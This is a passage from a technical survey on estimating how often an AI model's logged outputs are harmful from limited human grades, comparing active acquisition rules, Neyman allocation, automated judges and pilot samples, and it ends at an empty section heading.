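Relearning the settings can fail when harmful outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a first batch of 50 random grades has about a 60% chance of containing no harmful output. Relearning would then set the kernel variance and the noise variance to zero, because those values make 50 identical grades most probable. With these settings, the model predicts no harm with zero uncertainty, and the rule ranks all outputs equally. To prevent this, the company would need to set a minimum for the settings or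 give them a prior. Relearning also changes the scale of the reported variance from one round to the next, so Gao and Sejdinovic compare rules by their actual error rather than by how fast the model's uncertainty falls.

If the target is not a plain average of f, the grades collected so far can also directly guide the choice of what to grade next. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, studied the probability that an engineered system fails, meaning the share of operating conditions x under which its performance f(x) crosses a threshold u. A slow simulation computes each f(x). Conditions where f(x) is predicted to be far on the safe side of u don't need to be simulated, even if the exact value is uncertain. Simulation is more useful where the prediction is close to u, because f(x) could fall on either side. These predictions depend on the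 values already computed, so those values determine which conditions to simulate next.

For each candidate point, stepwise uncertainty reduction calculates how uncertain we would still be about which conditions fail after running the simulation there. It averages this uncertainty over the values the simulation might return, then runs the simulation at the point with the lowest average. This accounts for only the next step. The best possible strategy would also account for every later choice, but it is infeasible to compute beyond a few steps.

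Choosing which points to simulate can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. On a standard test problem with two inputs and a failure probability of 0.4%, Bect and colleagues started with 10 simulations. Their best variant needed an average of 16 more to get and stay within 10% of the answer from a sample of 30,000 points. Plain random sampling would need about 25,000 simulations for a standard error of 10%. A rule that takes less computation, which is to simulate wherever failure is most uncertain, needed 21 extra simulations to get within 10%, but about as many as the best variant (36) to get within 1%.

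Results like this are unlikely for harm rates. The test function has two inputs and is mostly smooth, and the simulation has no noise, so each run shows exactly how far the system is from failing. A yes-or-no grade doesn't show how close an answer is to being harmful. The approach would be more relevant if graders scored severity from 0 to 100 and the company counted scores above 70 as harmful, because a score of 5 would then mean that similar answers are probably well below that threshold. Graders' scores would still be noisy, and Bect and colleagues do not cover noisy simulators. They also warn that the usual way of learning the kernel settings may work badly when a selection rule has concentrated the data in one region.

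### Several harm rates at once

A company may want a harm rate for each topic, language or model version. Gao and Sejdinovic offer two rules for choosing outputs to grade when there are several such targets, both based on the targets' posterior covariance matrix. Their total-variance rule minimises the sum of the targets' variances, whereas the older rule of the same name uses the sum of the variances of individual predictions. Their information-gain rule minimises the determinant of the matrix, which is the product of the targets' variances when the targets are uncorrelated.

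Suppose the harm rate has a variance of 0.0004 for everyday requests and 0.04 for medical questions, and the two rates are uncorrelated. One possible grade would halve the first variance, and another would cut the second by a tenth. The total-variance rule picks the second grade, because it removes 0.004 instead of 0.0002. The information-gain rule picks the first, because it halves the product of the two variances, which the second grade would cut by only a tenth. With a single harm rate, the two rules always agree, because the sum and the product both equal its variance.

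When estimating several rates, the total-variance rule seems the better default if an error of one point matters equally for every rate. It also takes much less computation than the information-gain rule. Gao and Sejdinovic dropped the information-gain rule from most of their tests with continuous treatments, where the matrix could have had 250,000 rows.

If the company cares only about the difference between an old model's harm rate and a new one's, the relevant covariance for each candidate output is its covariance with the old model's rate minus its covariance with the new model's rate. A grade that would move both estimates by the same amount doesn't improve the estimate of the difference, however much it would improve the estimate of either rate alone.

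*Causal-EPIG* (2026) considers a similar choice for treatment effects that differ from person to person. One strategy in the paper reduces uncertainty about a person's outcomes both with and without the treatment, and another reduces uncertainty about the difference between them. Which strategy worked better depended on the regression method and on how the effect varied, so targeting the difference directly isn't always better, even when only the difference matters.

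### What the *ActiveCQ* theorem guarantees

Gao and Sejdinovic prove a bound on the posterior variance of each target after n labels:

variance ≤ η² + C γₙ / √n

Here η² is the variance that would remain if people labelled the entire pool, γₙ is the most information that any n labels could provide about the targets, and C is a constant. If γₙ grows more slowly than √n, the variance eventually falls to η².

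This guarantee is reassuring but weak. The variance of a uniform sample's harm rate falls in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than the bound requires, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the rule to random choice. The constant C could also be extremely large. In the proof, it grows with the size of the pool and with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the pool's kernel matrix. That eigenvalue approaches zero when two outputs have nearly identical features, and any log of 100,000 real prompts will contain near-duplicates.

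The theorem also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a label is worth less the more labels the company already has. Gao and Sejdinovic argue that this holds for whole-population averages, but their argument is about information on all the individual values in the average, and it isn't clear that it covers the average itself. If two harm probabilities are likely to err in opposite directions, either grade alone may reveal little about their sum while the two together determine it precisely. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the proof measures information about the regression function while the theorem refers to information about the targets, and they leave the link between the two to future work.

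More important for an auditor, the bound applies to the regression model's uncertainty, not its error. Suppose the model gives every output in group A the same harm probability. The rule then ranks these outputs equally, and the company might grade only the short ones to save money. The posterior variance would still fall as the formula predicts. But if long outputs are harmful more often, the estimated harm rate would end up too low, and the bound would not show this.

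### What happened in experiments

Gao and Sejdinovic compared their rules with random choice and several older rules, running each comparison 20 times. All methods used the same kind of Gaussian process, so the differences in results come from which outcomes each method selected. None of the data involved harm grades or language models.

The experiment most similar to estimating a harm rate for a whole pool estimates the average effect over a whole population. In simulated data with a few background variables, the rules that used the model's uncertainty all beat random choice by about the same amount. In the second dataset, IHDP, which combines simulated outcomes with real records of 747 children from a trial of early childhood support, no rule consistently beat random choice at estimating this average. Gao and Sejdinovic attribute this to the target population being nearly the same as the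 pool, and to the model having too few outcomes to learn from with 25 background variables.

The gains were much clearer when the target population differed from the pool. The third dataset, Lalonde, has records of 2,675 people from a study of job training. Gao and Sejdinovic built an artificial target population from it by replacing four of the variables with random numbers between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect in that population.

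| Rule | 20 labels | 60 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| Total variance of all predictions | 22.6 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 11.9 |
| BALD | 22.6 | 16.0 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| *ActiveCQ*, total variance of the targets | 22.6 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

The estimand-directed rule was more accurate with 60 labels than random choice was with 200. Choosing outputs to reduce the total variance of all predictions was less accurate than random choice throughout, as in the two-group example. BALD eventually matched the estimand-directed rule, whose main advantage over BALD was that it needed fewer labels to get there.

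Results were similar for subgroup effects. In the job-training data, random choice had an error of 10.8 after 200 labels, while the estimand-directed rule reached 8.2 after 60. On IHDP, the directed rules usually did better for subgroups, but they did badly when the target was the outcome under one fixed treatment, because very few of the children had received that treatment.

These results probably overstate slightly how well the method would work for harm grading. The simulated outcomes were continuous, with a noise variance of only 0.16, so each label gave far more information than a yes-or-no grade does. In the simulations, Gao and Sejdinovic also used 200 extra cases to decide when to stop fitting the model. A company doing the same would have to pay for 200 more grades.

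Song and colleagues give the best evidence that a whole-population average can benefit as well. Their test function has two inputs, and each method selected 100 units from a pool of 500. Over 50 runs, the typical error (multiplied by 1,000) was 7.42 for random choice, 1.28 for picking the most uncertain unit and 1.11 for *ACE*. When the experimenter could choose only the treatment and not the person, *ACE* did worse than the most-uncertain rule (5.65 against 4.75). In a harder version, where the experimenter chose people but could not control who got the treatment, *ACE* had the lowest error at 32.9, while picking the most uncertain person was slightly worse than random choice (49.9 against 45.8).

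*ACE* cut the error by a factor of nearly seven, while nothing reliably beat random choice on IHDP, most likely because the two problems differ in their number of inputs. A hundred well-spaced points cover a square thoroughly, leaving few places where a smooth function could take unexpected values. No practical number of points can cover a space of 25 variables as well, let alone a text embedding with hundreds.

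### What this means for a whole-pool harm rate

A company that wants the harm rate of its own logged outputs will probably gain little from an estimand-directed rule alone, because its target is the pool itself and there is no distribution shift to exploit. The pool and the target match even more closely than in most of the causal experiments. A medical dataset mixes patients who received different treatments, and the researcher may want the average outcome under just one of them, which creates some mismatch even for a whole-population average. There is no such mismatch if all 100,000 outputs come from a single assistant. The company's text features also look more like IHDP's 25 variables than like the inputs of a two-input test function.

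The case is better for a deployment rate. If group B makes up 30% of deployment traffic but only 10% of the pool, a grade in group B cuts the variance of the deployment rate by 0.00405 and a grade in group A by 0.00049. The estimand-directed rule splits its first ten grades evenly between the groups and brings the variance from 0.013 down to 0.0045. Ten uniform grades from the pool leave an average of 0.0075, and even 20 leave 0.0051. (Reducing the total variance of all predictions does nearly as well as the directed rule here, at 0.0046, but only because its usual preference for group B happens to suit the new weights.)

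But random choice from the pool is a weak baseline here. To estimate the deployment rate, the company needs a sample of deployment prompts, and it could grade the outputs for a random selection of those. Ten such grades would leave an average variance of 0.0052, so about three quarters of the apparent advantage comes from grading deployment outputs rather than from the acquisition rule. In the *ActiveCQ* experiments, random choice drew from the pool, so the results under distribution shift don't separate these two effects. The rule is most useful when the company isn't allowed to grade deployment conversations, for example for privacy reasons, and must rely on an older or public pool.

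Part of the gain for subgroups is also easy to get without a regression model. A company that wants the harm rate for medical questions can grade a random sample of them. The model becomes valuable when the subgroup is too small for that, as with the three 40-turn conversations.

### The same idea in model evaluation

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, come closest to the harm-rate problem because they measure a model's performance rather than a treatment's effect. They estimate the average loss of a fixed image classifier over a pool of images when they can get correct labels for only a few. They train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the probability of each label for each image. From these probabilities they compute the classifier's expected loss on every image, then average over the pool. If the loss is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a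 harmless one, this average is a regression-integral estimate of a harm rate, typically with neural networks in place of a Gaussian process.

Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because a surrogate that makes the same errors as the model can't predict them. The advice also applies to harm grading. If the company uses its own assistant as the judge whose scores feed the regression, the predictions may miss harms that the assistant fails to recognise.

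Their acquisition rule, XWED (expected weighted disagreement), adapts BALD. For a classifier, BALD gives a high score to an input when plausible versions of the surrogate make confident but conflicting predictions about it. XWED multiplies each term of that calculation by the loss, so disagreement counts only where it could affect the estimate. For yes-or-no harm, the score becomes

XWED(x) = −p̄ log p̄ + average of (p log p)

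where p is the probability of harm according to one version of the surrogate and p̄ is the average of p over all the versions.

Suppose the surrogate has two equally plausible versions, which put the chance of harm at 10% and 30% for one output and at 70% and 90% for another. BALD scores both outputs at 0.032. XWED scores the first at 0.026 and the second at 0.006, because a harmful grade would be more surprising for the first output and would do more to settle which version is right. With harm grades, XWED therefore gives higher scores to outputs that are probably harmless but might not be. Unlike scores from the Gaussian process rule with fixed settings, XWED scores also depend on earlier grades, because those grades change p.

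XWED is still less complete than the variance formula because it scores each output using only that output's own predictions, not how many other outputs resemble it. An output unlike any other and a typical medication question get the same score if they have the same predicted probabilities, although grading the medication question would give the company information about thousands of others. In the two-group example, XWED would not use the weights 0.9 and 0.1.

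Kossen and colleagues report that their estimator consistently beat the best earlier methods on image classification, and that XWED clearly improved on BALD. They acknowledge that an estimate built on a surrogate has weaker long-run guarantees than one built on random samples, because part of its error comes from what the surrogate cannot represent or has not learned. They think using a surrogate is usually still worthwhile when labels are few.

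Their estimator also allows the company to pick the highest-scoring output every time. Estimators with sampling weights, which stay accurate when the model is wrong, require the company to choose outputs at random with known probabilities. When Gao and Sejdinovic added similar randomness to their rules, BALD improved, but the estimand-directed rules seemed to become less effective.

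## How many human grades better sampling can save

Uniform sampling nearly matched the estimand-directed rule in the two-group example because every grade there had the same noise variance. The variance of a real yes-or-no grade depends on the output's harm probability f. It equals f(1 − f), which is 0.24 for a dosing answer with a 40% chance of harm and about 0.001 for a recipe with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The company can therefore reach the same precision with fewer grades if it grades more dosing answers and fewer recipes than uniform sampling would. A short formula gives the most grades it can save this way.

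### The ceiling

Suppose the company divides its pool into strata, which are groups of similar outputs, such as those with similar judge scores. Stratum h holds a share W_h of the pool and has a harm rate f_h. The company grades n_h random outputs from each stratum, finds the harmful fraction in each, and averages those fractions with the weights W_h. This estimate is unbiased however the company splits its grades, as long as every stratum gets some. Its variance is

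Σ W_h² f_h(1 − f_h) / n_h

At the best split, one more grade removes the same amount, about W_h² f_h(1 − f_h) / n_h², in every stratum, because otherwise moving a grade between strata would help. This means

n_h ∝ W_h √( f_h(1 − f_h) )

This is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each stratum gets grades in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its grades. Putting these numbers back into the variance gives

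best variance = ( Σ W_h √( f_h(1 − f_h) ) )² / n

The variance under uniform sampling is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the overall harm rate. Dividing this by the best variance gives a savings factor. A factor of 2 means the company needs half as many grades for the same precision.

If every output has its own harm probability f(x), the sum becomes an average of √(f(x)(1 − f(x))) over the pool, and the company should pick each output with a probability proportional to its value of that square root. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive a more general rule for estimates that also use a model's predictions, in which the sampling probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error. The two rules agree when the prediction is exactly f(x). Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate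 Outcomes*, give a version of the rule for strata, for studies in which people score essays by hand.

The ceiling describes a company that uses its beliefs about f to decide where to grade but bases its estimate only on the grades. If it really knew f, it could compute the average without grading. An estimate that also uses a regression model's predictions of f can beat the ceiling when those predictions are right, but it is biased when they are wrong.

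### Three pools

If half the outputs in a pool have a 10% chance of harm and the other half have a 50% chance, the standard deviations of their grades are 0.3 and 0.5. These average 0.4, so the lowest possible variance with n grades is 0.16/n, compared with 0.21/n for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling's variance is 1.31 times as large, so the best sampling scheme needs 24% fewer grades to match it. Although harm is five times as common in the second half, the standard deviation of the grades there is only about 1.7 times as large.

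The running example offers more. Suppose the judge flags 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs and 800 of those are harmful, with the other 200 harmful outputs hidden among the 98,000 it didn't flag. This judge catches 80% of the harm. The standard deviation of a grade is 0.49 for flagged outputs and 0.045 for unflagged ones, so the best variance is

(0.02 × 0.490 + 0.98 × 0.0451)² / n = 0.0029/n

Uniform sampling has a variance of 0.0099/n, about 3.4 times that of Neyman allocation, which sends 181 of every 1,000 grades to flagged outputs. Proportional allocation gives each group grades in proportion to its size, so it sends only 20 of every 1,000 to flagged outputs and reduces the variance by a factor of 1.46.

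If the judge flags the same number of outputs but catches only 500 of the 1,000 harmful ones, the factor for Neyman allocation drops to 1.6. The table shows how many grades would match the precision of 1,000 grades from uniform sampling.

| Pool | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 10% harm, half at 50% | 810 | 762 |
| 1% harm, judge catches 80% of it | 686 | 295 |
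| 1% harm, judge catches 50% of it | 881 | 622 |

To get an interval of plus or minus 0.2 points, the company needed about 9,500 grades with uniform sampling. With Neyman allocation, it would have needed about 2,800 using the 80% judge or 5,900 using the 50% judge. At $42 per specialist grade, that would save roughly $280,000 with the 80% judge or $150,000 with the 50% judge.

Harmful outputs that the judge misses reduce the savings far more than false alarms do. If all 1,000 harmful outputs were among the 2,000 flagged ones, active sampling would cut the number of human grades needed by a factor of 99, even though half the flags would be wrong. The factor falls to 9.6 if the judge flags 95% of the harmful outputs. With a judge that flags 80% of them, more than four fifths of the grades go to unflagged outputs, nearly all of which are harmless. Unflagged outputs make up 98% of the pool, so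 a small error in their harm rate has a large effect on the overall estimate. For this purpose, a company is better off with a judge that flags too much than one that flags too little.

Accuracy benchmarks look more like the first pool, since wrong answers there are common. Liu and colleagues' active-testing paper used the question set MMLU-Redux to compare allocations over strata built from a smaller model's uncertainty. Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations, which nobody would know in practice, still left 82.8% of the squared error of uniform sampling, a reduction by a factor of about 1.2. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro, which was 80.5%, from 200 human labels. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the true Neyman allocation, compared with about 2.8 for uniform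 sampling by the standard formula. Giving every stratum the same number of labels was much worse, at 4.56 points, because most of the labels went to strata with few questions. On such benchmarks, even knowing the standard deviations exactly helps little, whereas better sampling helps more when the harm rate is 1% and the judge is decent.

### What a constant-noise model gives up

The Gaussian process in *ActiveCQ* assumes constant noise σ², so the paper's sampling rule is close to proportional allocation. With the 80% judge, this rule reduces the number of human grades needed by a factor of 1.46 instead of 3.4.

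The model's initial uncertainty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the company sets that uncertainty to 20 points for the flagged group's harm rate and 1 point for the unflagged group's, and sets σ² to 0.0068, the average noise in the pool. The rule picks a flagged output first, but the model's uncertainty about that group soon falls so low that the rule picks mostly unflagged outputs. Only about 21 of the first 1,000 grades go to flagged outputs, when the best number is 181.

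Replacing σ² with f(1 − f) corrects the long-run split so that it matches Neyman allocation. But the company has to take f from the model's predictions, and an overconfident prediction can make the estimate much less accurate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often question-answering systems gave answers that their cited evidence supported. For one system, the automatic scores in the top stratum were almost exactly 1, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Because the predicted noise was near zero, the stratum's quota fell from 25 labels to 5, and the squared error of the final estimate rose by 72% compared with proportional allocation.

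Taking the square root of the predicted probability of harm matters a great deal when harm is rare. With the 80% judge, sampling in proportion to the probability itself would send 800 of 1,000 grades to flagged outputs. The factor would be 1.0, no better than uniform sampling, because grading so few unflagged outputs would cancel the gain from grading more flagged ones.

One of Zrnic and Candès's practical rules for yes-or-no labels has this weakness. It measures uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is twice the probability of harm when harm is rare. However, they blend their rules with uniform sampling in case the model is wrongly confident about some items. A half-and-half blend would raise the factor in this pool to 2.8.

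### The correlation between judge and grade

Proportional allocation has a simpler formula. Its variance is the average of f_h(1 − f_h) divided by n, so it removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between strata and leaves the part within them. With two strata, flagged and unflagged, this gives

variance = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's flag and the human grade. The 80% judge has a correlation of 0.56, so the variance falls by 0.56², or 31%. The 50% judge has a correlation of 0.34, and the variance falls by 12%.

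A company can get the same reduction without strata. It grades a uniform sample, checks whether the judge's average score in the sample is higher or lower than in the whole pool, and adjusts the harm rate accordingly. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, analysed this method for summaries and answers to questions. Their formula separates out disagreement between graders:

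savings factor = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the judge's correlation with the average opinion of many graders, and γ is the variance of individual grades around that average, divided by the variance of the average across outputs. If graders never disagree, γ is zero and the judge needs a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of grades needed. If γ is 1, even a perfect judge can only halve that number. Chaganty and colleagues measured values of γ between 0.36 and 1.23, so clearer grading instructions could save as many grades as a better judge by reducing disagreement.

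*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its scores with human labels cannot cut the number of labels by more than half. This limit applies to the 80% judge because it is wrong about 1.4% of outputs (1,200 false alarms and 200 misses), while the assistant is harmful in only 1%. Correcting this judge's scores reduces the labels needed by a factor of 1.46, which is within the theorem's limit of 2. Neyman allocation can reach a factor of 3.4 because the theorem concerns labels on randomly chosen outputs, and Neyman allocation grades some groups more heavily than others.

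Stratifying by judge score and correcting for it largely use the same information, so combining them saves less than the sum of their separate savings. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted outputs into ten score ranges with proportional quotas, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5% of the squared error.

Kim uses the correlation formula to plan how many human reviews a study needs. A study that would need n\* reviews without a judge needs n\*(1 − ρ²) with judge scores on a very large number of outputs. For n\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, that minimum is 60 reviews, and judge scores on 2,000 outputs bring the requirement down to 65. More judge scores help little when the correlation is weak. With n\* = 100, doubling the number of scores from 200 to 400 cuts the required reviews from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

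Kim also considers sampling at different rates where the judge is more or less reliable, and finds small savings. They reach 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely exceed 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. With the 80% judge, Neyman allocation saves much more, needing 57% fewer grades than proportional allocation. The results differ because Kim's formula gives human ratings the same overall variance in both groups, whereas for rare harm the variance of a grade is more than 100 times larger among flagged outputs than among unflagged ones. Kim's smaller figures are probably a better guide for quality ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, where scores vary in every group.

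### New prompts or repeated outputs

A company that wants to measure a new model's replay rate must also choose between grading one output from each of 1,000 prompts and grading five outputs from each of 200.

Let B be the variance across prompts of p(x), the probability that a fresh answer is harmful, and let M be the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the variance that comes from the randomness of the model's answers. With N prompts and R outputs from each, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

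(B + M/R) / N

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for coding tests. Repeating each prompt shrinks the M term but not the B term. If grading is the only significant cost, the company should hold the total number of grades, n = NR, fixed. The variance is then (R × B + M)/n, which grows with R, so one output per prompt is best.

The precision lost by grading several outputs per prompt depends on how harm is distributed across prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. Grading five outputs from each of 200 prompts gives a standard error of 0.70 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for one output from each of 1,000 prompts, because the four extra outputs per prompt add no information. If instead 5% of prompts each have a 20% chance of producing harm and the rest never do, the overall rate is still 1%, but the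 standard error with five outputs per prompt is 0.42.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition could reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.34. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where differences between questions made up 80% of the variance. Running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used the same number of model calls but ran new questions first.

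Repeats can pay when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c_p and an extra graded output costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of outputs per prompt is

R\* = √( (M/B) × (c_p / c_g) )

In the example where 5% of prompts have a 20% chance of harm, M/B is about 4.2, so a second output per prompt is worthwhile only if the cost of a new prompt, c_p, is more than about half the cost of a grade. This could happen if specialists write the prompts by hand. For a company with 100,000 logged prompts, c_p is close to zero, so a second output isn't worthwhile.

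When comparing two models, though, it helps to use the same prompts for both. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collected eight responses from each of several models to the same 200 prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the others, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when you subtract one harm rate from another. To get this benefit, you have to keep each prompt's results together when calculating the interval for the difference.

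### Estimating the ceiling from a pilot

The company doesn't know its factor in advance, but could estimate it by grading a small random sample from each stratum, called a pilot, and putting the observed harm rates into the ceiling formula.

This works reasonably well when harm is common. In the pool with rates of 10% and 50%, a pilot of 50 grades from each half might find 5 and 25 harmful outputs. The exact 95% interval for the lower rate runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. If the other rate is held at 50%, the factor ranges from 1.1 to 1.7 over that interval, with a best guess of 1.31.

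When harm is rare, a pilot estimates this factor badly. Suppose the company grades 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs with the 80% judge and finds 40 harmful ones in the flagged group, as expected. It has an 82% chance of finding none in the unflagged group, in which case the formula gives a factor of 83. If it finds one, the formula gives 1.5. The true factor is 3.4, and no result of this pilot would give anything close to that. Even if the company grades 1,000 unflagged outputs and finds two harmful ones, about the expected number, the factor could be anywhere from 1.7 to 13.

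Kim similarly warns that if a pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few human reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

The split between groups is much easier to get right than the factor, because the variance changes slowly around the best split and a rough guess loses little. The company can apply the weak prior of half a harmful and half a harmless output to each group. If none of the 100 graded unflagged outputs were harmful, it would then assign 125 of the next 1,000 grades to flagged outputs; if one were harmful, it would assign 76. The actual factors for those 1,000 grades would be 3.3 and 2.9 respectively, both close to the maximum of 3.4.

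Without an adjustment like this, the company would stop grading any group in which the pilot found no harm. In experiments with two treatments, Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, use an equal split in this case. Splitting grades equally between flagged and unflagged outputs gives a factor of 2.4 for the 80% judge but only 1.0 for the 50% judge, so the weak prior looks safer.

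Cai and Rafi also show that basing the allocation on a pilot can make the estimate less precise when even the best allocation would gain little. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, allocation based on the pilot is worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. The problem is worse for outcomes with occasional extreme values, and a grade that is almost always 0 and very rarely 1 is a severe case.

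The judge's scores can make the split of human grades more stable. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a fifth of their labels for a pilot. Quotas based on the pilot gave larger errors than quotas based on automatic scores alone for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave smaller errors than the scores alone for 17 of the 19, but the usual confidence intervals then missed the true value too often.

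A company with the 80% judge could therefore use 200 pilot grades to choose its split, but it couldn't be sure from them that 2,800 grades would be enough. A safer budget would be 5,900 grades, which assumes that the judge misses half the harm.

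## Where real prompts and human grades break the regression model

A stratified average is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the company samples at random within each stratum. The regression-integral estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased under the same condition. With 1,000 grades and a pool of 100,000, it uses predictions in place of the other 99,000 grades, and those predictions depend on assumptions about the prompts, the graders and how the company picked its outputs. All of these assumptions fail to some degree on a real log. The stated variance often doesn't reflect these failures, because it is calculated under the same assumptions.

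### Similar text, different harm

The kernel assigns similar harm probabilities to outputs with similar features. Embeddings capture topic and wording, but harm can depend on a single word. A question about a safe dose of paracetamol for an adult has nearly the same embedding as one about a dose for a cat, but a dose that is safe for the adult could kill the cat. If the embedding covers only the latest message, it also leaves out earlier context, such as the user mentioning thirty messages before that they wanted to die.

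Suppose the pool has 5,000 dosing questions with nearly identical features, and the assistant gives harmful answers to the 250 about pets. Those 250 answers account for a quarter of all the harm in the pool. If the company grades 15 of the 5,000 at random, it has a 46% chance of picking none about pets. The regression model would then predict almost no harm for the whole cluster, and its posterior variance would fall as far as if the 15 grades had established the cluster's true harm rate.

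Over many random samples, those with too many pet questions offset these misses, so the estimate is noisy but not badly biased. An acquisition rule can upset that balance. The estimand-directed rule favours typical outputs, because they resemble the largest number of other outputs. If harm occurs mostly in unusual outputs, the estimate will tend to be too low.

To test whether the features predict harm at all, the company can hold back some randomly chosen grades and predict them both with the model and with the average of the remaining grades. If the model's mean squared error is no lower than the average's, its predictions don't help, and the plain fraction graded harmful in a uniform sample is a better estimate.

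This test is weak when harm is rare. The 80% judge, for example, flags 2,000 outputs and catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A model that had learned the harm rates of flagged and unflagged outputs perfectly would have an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0099 for the constant. With 1,000 held-out grades, that gap is typically only 1.7 times its standard error, and with 200 it is smaller than its standard error. Cross-validation, in which every grade is held out once, at least avoids setting aside grades that the company can't spare.

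The company should also compare the average prediction with the average grade on the held-out outputs. A model can beat the constant and still predict too high or too low on average, which is the error that matters for a harm rate.

### Yes-or-no grades

Gao and Sejdinovic assume Gaussian noise with the same variance for every outcome. This assumption leads to too few grades for the suspicious outputs and also makes the stated uncertainty wrong. Suppose the company grades 20 outputs on each of two topics and finds no harmful ones on the first and ten on the second. With the weak prior, equivalent to half a harmful and half a harmless output, the posterior standard deviation is 3.3 percentage points for the first topic and 10.7 for the second. A Gaussian process with its noise variance set to the pool's average of 0.0099 would give about 2.2 points for both, making the second topic's interval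 about a fifth as wide as it should be.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) count yes-or-no labels directly and give each prompt its own beta distribution (a distribution over probabilities between 0 and 1). They treat the prompts as independent, so a label on one doesn't change the estimate for another. They note that a Gaussian process over embeddings could link the prompts, but this would require further assumptions and much more computation. Independence works for their benchmarks because they have only 15 to 100 prompts, few enough to run each one several times.

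It would work very badly for a pool of 100,000 outputs with 1,000 grades. Under the same weak prior, each ungraded output would keep its prior average of 50%. If the graders found ten of the 1,000 harmful, the estimated harm rate would be 49.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

A compromise is Gaussian process classification, which passes f through an S-shaped curve so that every prediction stays between 0 and 1. The exact formulas for the mean and variance then no longer apply, so the company has to approximate both. To check whether the switch is worthwhile, it can group held-out grades by predicted harm and compare the variance in each group with σ². Predictions below zero also suggest that the regression model fits poorly.

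### Settings learned from ten harmful outputs

A uniform sample of 1,000 outputs contains about ten harmful ones, and the company has to learn the kernel's settings largely from those ten. Quite different length-scales may fit those ten outputs about equally well. The usual method picks the best-fitting values and then computes the variance as if they were known exactly.

A length-scale that is too long makes the stated variance too small. Suppose the pool covers 100 topics of equal size, whose harm rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the fitted model treats all topics as alike, the acquisition rule won't favor spreading grades across topics, and the company might collect 100 grades from each of ten topics. The estimate's standard deviation would be about 0.31 points according to the model, but its true value would be 0.43, because the ten topics may not be typical of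 the hundred. A nominal 95% interval would contain the harm rate only about 84% of the time. The company may not be able to detect the mistake from the data, because ten harmful grades spread over ten topics could easily look consistent with a single shared rate.

The company can refit the model with several plausible length-scales and see how much the estimate and interval change, or average over the settings. A more demanding check uses the judge's labels, which cover the whole pool, so the company knows exactly what share of outputs the judge labeled harmful. It can treat these labels as human grades, run the entire procedure a few hundred times, and count how often the interval contains the known share. If coverage is poor here, it will probably be poor with human grades too. Good coverage is less reassuring, because the judge is a model that labels outputs from their text, and its labels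 may be easier to predict from text features than human grades are.

### Grades that came from user reports

*ActiveCQ* also relies on three conditions from causal inference, each of which has a counterpart in harm grading. In harm grading, no unmeasured confounding means that, among outputs with the same features, the graded ones are no more or less likely to be harmful than the rest. This holds automatically when a rule selects outputs for grading using only their features, but it may not hold for grades the company already had when it started.

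User reports are the obvious source of bias. Suppose the pool has 10,000 medical answers, 5% of them harmful, and users report 10% of the harmful answers and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Staff would then grade about 50 harmful answers and 48 harmless ones, and a model fitted to those grades would predict a harm rate of 51% for medical questions. This error alone would add 4.6 percentage points to the estimate for the whole pool.

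Reports can also make the estimate too low, since a user who asks for help breaking into an ex-partner's phone and gets it has no reason to complain. Letting graders skip outputs that upset them has a similar effect, because some of the worst outputs will go ungraded.

The company can easily detect this failure by having graders check 100 randomly chosen medical answers, where they should find about five harmful ones, not 51. It can then leave the reported outputs out of the fit, or use them only to write grading guidelines and train graders.

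### Prompts missing from the pool

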